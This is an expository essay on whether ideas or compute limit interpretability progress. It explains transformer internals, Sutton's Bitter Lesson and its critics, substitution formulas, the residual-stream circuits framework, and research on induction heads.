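# Conceptual breakthroughs versus compute as drivers of interpretability progress

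## The question, the terms and the bitter lesson

Interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of unlabeled numerical weights until the network performs well, but they do not specify what the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations into parts people can understand. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

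Two inputs could determine how fast researchers close that gap. One is ideas, particularly conceptual advances, which are new ways to describe or decompose a network that let researchers answer previously unanswerable questions. The other is computing power, or compute. Which has been scarcer matters to anyone deciding whether to hire theorists or buy processors, and the answer may have changed between 2021 and 2026, when most of the relevant episodes took place.

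### From tokens to predictions

Nearly all of those episodes concern transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

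h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for a set of attention heads, the parts that move information from one token position to another. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. A final matrix multiplication puts the result into the stream. In "The cat chased its", for example, a head might carry information about "cat" to the position of "its".

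An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the length of the stream. An activation is any number or vector the network computes along the way. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector inside a layer, usually of the long vector in the middle of an MLP. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

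Anyone who has a model's weights can read every activation for any input, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. It is much harder to say what those activations mean.

Neurons would be easy to interpret if each one stood for one thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and that pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so the inputs that activate them have no clear common theme. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

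A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. Suppose that, in a toy case with two neurons, a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the neurons have the values 3 and 4. The strength of the feature is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Neither neuron alone represents the feature, and either may also contribute to other features. Treating features as straight directions is a working approximation, since some seem to follow curved surfaces. Barez and colleagues also caution that even when adding a direction to the activations makes a model refuse or comply, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

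A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as comparing two numbers. The parts may be attention heads, MLP layers or features, and the connections carry information between them. Researchers test a proposed circuit mainly by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network to see what changes.

The step from neurons to directions is an example of a conceptual advance. The network and its activations stay the same, but researchers look for meaning in directions instead of individual neurons, and this changes which computations are worth running.

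### Sutton's essay

The best-known argument for compute over insight comes from the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claimed that general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount were fixed. On that assumption, using human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better.

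Sutton rested the lesson on four historical observations:

1. Time and again, people working on AI have put their own knowledge of a problem into the systems they design.
2. The approach brings early gains every time, and the researcher enjoys it.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and it can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

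According to Sutton, search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation they use. Search works through large numbers of possibilities, as a chess program does when it looks many moves ahead. Learning adjusts a system based on data or its own play.

In each of Sutton's cases, methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, massive deep search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed about twenty years later, through search combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer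 vision, researchers had programmed systems to look for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed image features. Deep networks replaced all of these and kept only convolution (the same small filter applied across the whole image) and a few built-in invariances.

The essay's second point, quoted less often, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry. Sutton argued that designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He wanted agents that can make discoveries, and thought that building in our own discoveries makes it harder to see how discovering works.

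Two early replies to Sutton's essay questioned how much its history proves. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, pointed out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was a hybrid. It evaluated up to about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which encoded expert chess knowledge. One feature, which concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen also objected that the word "ultimately" leaves the timescale open, so a method that wins in the end may be the wrong choice for the next ten years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, written a week after Sutton's essay, argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work rather than disappeared. People designed convolution so that a network doesn't have to learn from scratch that objects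 can appear anywhere in an image. People also choose the architecture, the training regime and the labels.

The trend in Sutton's cases holds despite these replies, and Nielsen grants that later systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, support it. But the replies show that the success of a scaled-up method is weak evidence that ideas were plentiful, because someone first had to think of the method.

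Sutton wrote about building capable agents and did not discuss how to explain them. His examples all concern performance, such as winning a game or recognising speech. Applying the lesson to interpretability therefore takes an extra step, and there are two ways to make it.

Sceptics usually invoke the bitter lesson to question whether interpretability is useful for making better models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes their argument that if insights from interpretability lead to highly customised designs, simple designs with more compute will overtake them. He rejects the premise that the insights lead to such designs, using the way transformers keep track of word order as his example. Researchers studied the limits of the original scheme, which marked each position with a fixed code, and found alternatives that could handle far longer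 texts. Potts argues that more compute on the old scheme would not have been enough, and the new schemes built in no human knowledge about language.

The other version, which applies the lesson inside interpretability, is the one that bears on which input is scarce. A researcher's hand-made account of a circuit corresponds to hand-coded chess knowledge, and a method that learns its own account of the network, given enough compute, corresponds to search. Potts's reply does not address this version. Sutton's second point makes it harder to dismiss, because mechanistic interpretability is looking for something very close to a simple way to think about the contents of a trained network.

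### Three things called compute

People who claim that compute drives interpretability often conflate three uses of compute. Training compute produces the model under study. Researchers use analysis compute to study that model by running it to collect activations, fitting tools to those activations and repeating ablations. The third kind runs AI systems that do research themselves and may one day supply ideas as well as labour.

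*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes almost the same distinctions for AI research in general. It separates training compute, experimental compute and the inference compute used to run automated researchers, and its model covers only the last. Analysis compute is interpretability's closest equivalent to experimental compute.

The distinction matters because more training compute changes the model that researchers have to explain, and may not make it easier to explain. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine vision models, and found none of the state-of-the-art models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network almost a decade older. If anything, the newest models seemed harder to interpret. By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language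 Models* (2026) found that all four of its interpretability measures improved with training compute in language models designed to be interpretable. These findings are compatible because the first study used human judgements of ordinary vision models, while the second used automatic measures of purpose-built language models. Training compute may therefore help only once somebody has had the idea of designing models to be interpretable.

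A larger model takes more compute to run, so each pass over it uses more analysis compute. A laboratory could use ten times as much analysis compute as before and still examine its newest model less thoroughly.

### When an input is binding

Saying that ideas or compute "limit" progress is vague without saying what more of each would achieve. The binding input is the one that would raise progress most if increased, with the others held at their present amounts. Ideas and compute have no common unit, so it makes sense to compare equal proportional increases, such as doubling each.

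Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that jointly produce something. With Y for progress, I for ideas and C for compute, it reads:

Y = [a·I^r + (1−a)·C^r]^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on ideas. The number r, which is at most 1, sets how far one input can stand in for the other. When r is positive the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When r is negative they are complements, and the scarcer one puts a ceiling on the result. (At r = 0 the formula itself breaks down, and a simple product, I^a·C^(1−a), takes its place.)

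Take a = 0.5, hold ideas fixed at I = 1, and let compute grow:

| Compute, C | Progress, Y, if r = −1 | Progress, Y, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 (rounded) | 266 |

With r = −1, the formula reduces to Y = 2C/(C + 1), which stays below 2 however large C becomes. A hundredfold increase in compute almost doubles progress. With r = 0.5, the same increase multiplies progress by about thirty.

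Which input binds therefore depends on r. Suppose C = 100 and I = 1. If r = −1, doubling compute raises Y only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling ideas raises it to 3.92, so ideas bind. If r = 0.5, doubling ideas raises Y from 30.25 to 32.6, while doubling compute raises it to 57.3, so compute binds. Someone who thinks insight is the scarce input and someone who trusts the bitter lesson may therefore agree on all the quantities and disagree only about r.

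These numbers illustrate the dispute and are not estimates for interpretability, where nobody has a unit for ideas. Even for AI research as a whole, where data exist, the estimates conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted the same kind of formula to four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, with research compute and cognitive labour as the inputs. They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−r). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they measured compute in raw terms, they found σ = 2.58, which means labour could readily replace compute. When they instead measured how many experiments a company could run near the scale of the largest models, σ was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means the inputs were almost perfect complements. They had only 27 observations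 and assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute, so neither figure is very reliable. But the result reversed because they changed what they counted as compute, and interpretability researchers face the same choice whenever the models they study grow.

In the absence of an estimate, the historical record has to serve. Four questions bring it to bear on any one advance:

1. Was enough compute available before the idea? If the hardware of five years earlier could have run the decisive experiment, a lack of compute does not explain the wait.
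2. Did anyone spend more compute without the idea, and with what result? This is the nearest thing to a control group. A large effort that stalled for want of the right description counts in favour of ideas.
3. How much compute did the first success need? A result from one small model on one processor differs from a result that only a large laboratory could have produced.
4. What did scale add afterwards? More compute may only repeat the finding on bigger models, or it may reveal things that the small version could not show.

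The answers can overstate the case for insight. Failed ideas mostly leave no papers behind, so a history of successes makes insight look more reliable than it was. Plentiful computation may also have prompted an idea by letting somebody try a dozen bad ones in an afternoon. And a first success that took little compute does not count against Sutton, because his second observation is that human insight does well early on. The fourth question, about what happened later, is the one that tests his claim.

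### What would count as progress

Answering any of the four questions requires a way to recognise success. This was easy in Sutton's cases, because a chess program wins or loses. Interpretability has no agreed measure of success, and "progress" in the field may mean at least three things.

Progress may mean more faithful explanations, which more closely match what the network computes. Barez and colleagues measure part of this with necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers ablate the parts they have identified. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, and 9% after the ablation, necessity is 1 − 9/90 = 0.9. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when they ablate everything else.

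It may also mean coverage, the proportion of a model or a behaviour that the explanation accounts for. One common way to measure coverage is to replace a layer's activations with a reconstruction from the identified features and calculate how much of the model's predictive ability is recovered. If the prediction error is 2 for the intact model, 10 with the layer's activations knocked out and 2.8 with the reconstruction, the recovery is 7.2 out of a possible 8, or 90%. Coverage trades off against intelligibility, since a complete copy of the network would score perfectly on both faithfulness and coverage but explain nothing.

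Progress may also mean usefulness, and there is less evidence of that. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that reviewers for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as insufficiently actionable. The same paper cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did, though a method that steers poorly by comparison can still describe the network correctly.

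Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation: faithfulness of attribution, completeness, stability under changes that should not matter, causal validity, and whether people can understand and use the result. They concede that their metrics are "not uniquely correct", that the thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding, and that a full evaluation can require too many resources for large studies. Even with automatic measures, researchers must choose which ones to prioritise. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, no split of a training budget between model size and data was best on all four measures. More data improved alignment with known concepts, while a larger model helped keep the concepts separate.

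The lack of a score has misled the field before. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that reliance on intuition had in some cases produced "illusory progress". Their two case studies were saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, and the interpretation of single neurons. In both, researchers could collect persuasive examples without stating a hypothesis that an experiment might refute. Compute can make this worse, because it lets researchers attach plausible labels to a million neurons instead of one, whether or not the labels are right.

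## Rewriting the transformer around its residual stream, 2021

In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which rewrote the transformer's equations in a different form that produces the same outputs. They applied these equations to models with at most two layers and no MLPs, where they could trace some predictions from the input tokens through the weights to the output. Researchers had by then spent several years studying larger transformers with other methods, so the episode allows a rough comparison between a new idea and more work with existing methods.

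### Attention maps and probes

The transformer dates from 2017, and much of the early research on its internals concerned BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in masked words. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. Many used attention maps, which show how heavily an attention head at one position draws on each of the others. Others used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

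Both methods produced real findings. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) tested whether single attention heads link a word or phrase such as "she" to the earlier phrase it refers to. One head beat a string-matching baseline by more than 10 percentage points and came close to a simple rule-based system. Probing studies recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's activations.

But it was unclear whether BERT used any of this. Rogers and colleagues cite experiments in which its predictions stayed the same after researchers shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects, so it may not have needed the grammar that probes could find. They also repeat one probing paper's warning that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". A sufficiently complex probe may even compute much of the grammar itself instead of finding it in BERT. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*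 (2019) stated that the exact mechanisms behind the model's performance "still remain unclear".

Rogers and colleagues put part of the blame on scale, because the size of these models limited how much researchers could experiment with training and run ablations. If they were right, more compute for analysis would have helped. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by making the model smaller.

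### Reading from and writing to a shared sum

Elhage and colleagues started from the residual stream, which at any depth equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its results by another and adding them to the stream. Because the stream does no processing of its own, they treated it as a communication channel between layers.

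Any two layers therefore have a direct connection, however many others lie between them. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 writes along the direction (1, 0, 2), and a neuron in layer 5 reads the stream with the weights (3, 5, −1). The strength of their connection is 1×3 + 0×5 + 2×(−1) = 1. If the later neuron's first weight were 2 instead of 3, the strength would be zero. Elhage and colleagues called these products "virtual weights". For whole layers, the virtual weights are the later layer's input matrix times the earlier layer's output matrix. The model's code does not contain them, but anyone can calculate them from the model's weights.

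*The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), an explainer based on the Anthropic paper, cautions that although layers' finished outputs add up, the network as a whole is not linear, because later layers read the sum through nonlinear operations. One of these, layer normalisation, rescales the stream before each read. Elhage and colleagues folded most of it into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scale factor that varies with the input.

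"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies the connections between layers instead of the residual stream itself because the stream is hard to interpret directly. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as do the later layers, and they all communicate through the stream. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads free up room by reading information and writing its negative. The stream's individual coordinates also need not mean anything, since one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour.

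### Where a head looks and what it copies

The usual description of an attention layer joins the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies this by a single output matrix. If r₁ and r₂ are the results of two heads, and W₁ and W₂ are the matching blocks of the matrix, then:

[W₁ W₂] · [r₁; r₂] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

The heads in a layer therefore act independently, and each adds its own output to the stream.

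A single head simplifies in a similar way. Let xⱼ be the stream at position j, and let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The head turns xⱼ into a value with the matrix W_V and converts the weighted sum of values into an output with W_O. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, so W_O·W_V can become a single matrix, W_OV. The query and key matrices likewise appear only as the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K. The head then has two equations:

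output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ)

Softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights. W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. An attention map shows only the result of W_QK, which is one reason maps alone explained so little.

### The path expansion

In a one-layer model without MLPs, these pieces give an equation for the whole network. Write the token at position i as tᵢ, a column of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, and let W_E and W_U be the embedding and unembedding matrices. The stream starts as xᵢ = W_E·tᵢ. Adding the output of every head h and multiplying the total by W_U gives:

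scores at i = W_U·W_E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · W_U·W_OVʰ·W_E·tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues called this step the path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from input to output.

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can capture only two-token statistics, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". A model with no layers has only this term.

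Each head contributes a term that involves three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token and a candidate for the next token. The team called these combinations skip-trigrams because the source may be any distance back. The matrix W_Eᵀ·W_QK·W_E, called the QK circuit, gives how strongly each current token attends to each possible source, ignoring position. The matrix W_U·W_OV·W_E, called the OV circuit, gives how much each source raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

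An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Suppose a model has one head and the word "keep" appears earlier in the text. The head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 when the current word is "in" and 0.6 when it is "at", and the remaining attention has no effect. Through the OV circuit, "keep" adds 3 times the attention weight to the score of "mind" and 2 times the attention weight to the score of "bay".

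| Context | Next word | Direct path | Head | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | mind | 1 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 3.4 |
| keep … in | bay | 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| keep … at | mind | 0 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| keep … at | bay | 1 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 2.2 |

The head correctly raises the probability of "keep … in mind", but it also raises that of the nonsensical "keep … at mind". If "mind" and "bay" were the only candidates after "at", the direct path alone would give "bay" a probability of 73%, and the head would reduce it to 60%. Other numbers could make the errors smaller, but no single head can raise both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising "keep … at mind" and "keep … in bay". This is because the current word determines only how much attention "keep" receives, and that amount multiplies its effects on "mind" and "bay" alike. Elhage and colleagues predicted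 this kind of error from the equations, illustrated it with this phrase, and frequently found such errors in trained heads.

The team's real one-layer models mostly copied earlier tokens. In one model, 10 of 12 heads raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, according to a summary measure that the team considered good but imperfect evidence. Other patterns needed outside knowledge to interpret. For example, "Israel" followed later by "K" raised the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

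With two layers, the product has two factors. Multiplying them out with twelve heads per layer gives 13 × 13 = 169 paths: the direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer. A first-layer head can also change where a second-layer head attends, which is how two-layer models form induction heads.

To test whether the 144 pairs mattered, the team ran the model several times with its attention weights frozen. In one run, they kept the heads' outputs out of the stream, leaving only the direct path, and saved what each head would have added. In the next, they put those saved outputs in, which added the single-head paths. They compared the prediction error after each run to measure how much paths of each length contributed, and found that the pairs contributed little. This took only a few runs, whereas the time needed to calculate every path separately grows exponentially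 with depth. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths.

### A form nobody would want to run

Elhage and colleagues observed that people usually describe transformers the way they would code them for efficiency. They argued that when a computation has many equivalent forms, the easiest to interpret is probably not the most efficient to run, and that their own version would be "horribly inefficient".

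At the paper's typical sizes, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head works with 64. Applying W_V and then W_O to one vector takes 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 multiplications, while the merged W_OV takes 768 × 768 = 589,824, six times as many. The difference is much larger for the token tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a single head's OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries, but two matrices with 6.4 million entries in total contain the same information.

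The analysis could still take little compute. Elhage and colleagues recommended keeping the large matrices in factored form, so that a calculation on a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix becomes one on a 64 × 64 matrix. In their experience, the right algorithm often turned a painfully slow job on a graphics processor into an instant one on an ordinary processor.

### Whether it could have come sooner

Lack of compute does not explain why this work came only in 2021. The smaller version of BERT, released in 2018, had twelve layers, so a laboratory of that time could have trained a two-layer model with no MLPs, and the rest of the work was mostly matrix algebra.

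Experiments on large models did inform the framework, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the systems for training such models. One contributor, for example, found evidence of neurons that clear space in the stream, which helped suggest the idea of the stream as a communication channel. The published demonstration needed little compute, but without access to larger models the team might not have found the idea, or trusted that it would matter beyond toy models.

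The BERT studies are the closest thing to a control group. They covered bigger models and took far more combined effort, but left the mechanism unexplained. However, most of them were not attempting the same task. Elhage and colleagues thought the largest difference was in goals, because they wanted an end-to-end account and earlier researchers had mainly described attention patterns. More description did not explain the mechanism, but a determined attempt at reverse-engineering might still have succeeded without the new equations.

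Most of the algebra had also already been published. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image classifiers in which each block adds its output to a running sum. They noted that data can pass through or skip each of n blocks, which gives 2ⁿ paths. They could delete almost any single block from a 110-layer network with no noticeable effect, while deleting any layer from an older, sequential design reduced accuracy to chance. But their blocks were nonlinear, so the paths remained nested inside one another and did not separate into terms that could be studied individually.

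Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, came much closer. Nine months before the Anthropic paper, they merged the same pairs of matrices and wrote the output of a pure attention network as a sum over paths through its heads. They used the sum to prove that without skip connections (the additions that create the residual stream) or MLPs, the vectors at all positions rapidly become identical as the network gets deeper. They studied what such networks can express, and did not use the paths to work out what any trained model had learned.

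A third precursor, the logit lens, required only a public model. A blogger with the pseudonym nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It multiplies the residual stream partway through a network by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2 this often produced sensible guesses at the next token, which improved with depth, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Elhage and colleagues saw their approach as starting from a similar observation, but they then traced the stream back to the separate heads that had written to it.

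"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not claim that any of its points are necessarily new. It credits Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure and presents its own contribution as applying this kind of thinking to mechanistic interpretability. The episode is therefore a weaker example of solitary insight than it first appears. The equations were already available, but few people wanted to use them to interpret a trained network. Using them this way still counts as a conceptual advance, because it let researchers answer questions that attention maps and probes had left open, and more computation on those older methods would not have answered them.

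### The other two-thirds of the parameters

In 2026, Barez and colleagues still called the additive view of the residual stream central to mechanistic interpretability, because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from individual components. But the complete expansion into paths works only for attention, and even there it does not make a model easy to understand. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, because they could look up any entry but nobody could hold billions of them in mind.

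The expansion into a sum of paths does not work for MLPs. Suppose a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and two paths deliver 3 and −2 to it. Its output is 1. Treating the paths separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. An informal online note, *The residual expansion*, tried to extend the sum of paths to MLPs, but a commenter pointed out this error and the writer conceded it. Mathematical work on the problem has continued, and *On residual network depth* (2025) describes a more formal attempt to decompose residual networks into paths, known as Jet Expansions.

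MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that researchers who ignored MLPs could understand less than a third of the parameters, since many attention heads interact with MLPs. They called this gap a major weakness of their work. Virtual weights still show what feeds into a neuron and where its output goes, but that helps only if the neuron has a recognisable meaning. Neurons about 5% of the way through a model often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elsewhere the team struggled even to form hypotheses, and suspected superposition was the reason.

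## Induction heads, 2021 to 2022, and their later revision

Elhage and colleagues found a circuit in their two-layer models that their one-layer models lacked. It consists of two attention heads and continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. A few months later, a larger team at Anthropic argued that this circuit probably also explains most of what large language models learn from their prompts. Later researchers have confirmed part of that claim and revised the rest.

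### Copying what came next

Suppose a model's input is "Zelda Quill smiled. Zelda", where each word and the full stop is one token, and the name Zelda Quill never appeared in its training data. The best guess for the next token is "Quill", and two attention heads in successive layers can produce it.

| Position | Token | What the first head adds to the stream | Match with "Zelda" |
|---|---|---|---|
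| 1 | Zelda | nothing useful | weak |
| 2 | Quill | "Zelda came before me" | strong |
| 3 | smiled | "Quill came before me" | weak |
| 4 | . | "smiled came before me" | weak |
| 5 | Zelda | "a full stop came before me" | weak |

The first head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The stream at position 2 then contains both the current token, "Quill", and the preceding token, "Zelda".

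The induction head sits in the next layer. At position 5 it computes its query from the current token, "Zelda". Its key matrix reads the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at each position represents the preceding token. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, which raises the score of "Quill".

A one-layer model cannot do this because it computes the key at position 2 from "Quill" alone, regardless of what came before. A head at the second "Zelda" could attend to the first, but copying from there would only predict "Zelda" again. The model could memorise a skip-trigram linking "Quill" and "Zelda", but it would need a separate entry for every pair. The two-layer circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

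Induction heads can work in more than one way. In GPT-2, the Anthropic team saw evidence of a version in which the earlier head finds the previous "Zelda" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in large transformers. They could not read the circuit directly from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. A head qualifies if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

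"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and 200 snapshots each. Six full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and 14 or 15 snapshots each. The study also included more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

The team measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. A model that makes good use of context should have a lower loss at the 500th token.

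In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models). It rose from less than 0.15 nats (natural-log units) to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump. The team called this a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

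The change also affected individual predictions as the mechanism implies. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the family, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All of this could still be a coincidence of timing. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn around then to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the modified models, each head blends the key at a position with the key at the position before:

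new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With s = 0.3, the key at "Quill" is 30% "Quill" and 70% "Zelda", so a single layer can find the match without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this "smeared key" did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although the team concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, and larger models might have other mechanisms.

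Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence graded as causal comes mainly from ablations, which the team ran only on the small models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

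For large models, the team had examples instead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another handled made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The team took such heads as a sign that the same circuit could match on meaning as well as on exact tokens.

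Researchers found the circuit in a two-layer model with about 5 million weights in its attention layers. The largest model in the follow-up was more than 2,000 times that size. With the mechanism already known, the team used the extra compute to check that the phase change occurs at every size they tried and to find heads in a large model that do more than copy.

Limited compute also restricted the evidence where the argument was weakest. Ablations took more compute than any other measurement, so the project ran none on the full-scale models. They were feasible for the small models because the work could be split into many single-GPU jobs and often ran on spare capacity.

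### Why the change is sudden

The 2022 study established when induction heads appear but not why they appear so abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this by training a two-layer attention-only model on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a repeat of one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. Accuracy stalled at 50%, with the model guessing between the two labels, and then quickly rose to almost 100%.

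Their new technique, clamping, fixes part of the computation at its ideal values throughout training, so the model has to learn only the rest. They identified three components: the first-layer step that copies the previous token forward, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. When they clamped everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start. It fell nearly as smoothly when the model had to learn only the match. The loss dropped abruptly in ordinary training because the model had to learn all three components together.

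A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three components, and suppose the model succeeds when their product is 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and each training step changes a in proportion to (1 − abc)·bc. If all three start at 0.1, this quantity is about 0.01, so a barely changes. If b and c are clamped at 1, it is 0.9, or ninety times as much. Without clamping, each component's growth depends on the strength of the other two, so progress is slow until all three have grown enough to speed each other up.

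Singh and colleagues also found that ablating one head at a time can make a head seem unimportant when it is only redundant. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads compensated, yet that head alone still achieved about 98% accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own ablations.

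All of these experiments ran on a 2018 MacBook Pro, and a standard training run took about seven minutes. Singh and colleagues said they chose small models partly because academic compute was limited, but they did not need more compute to answer their question.

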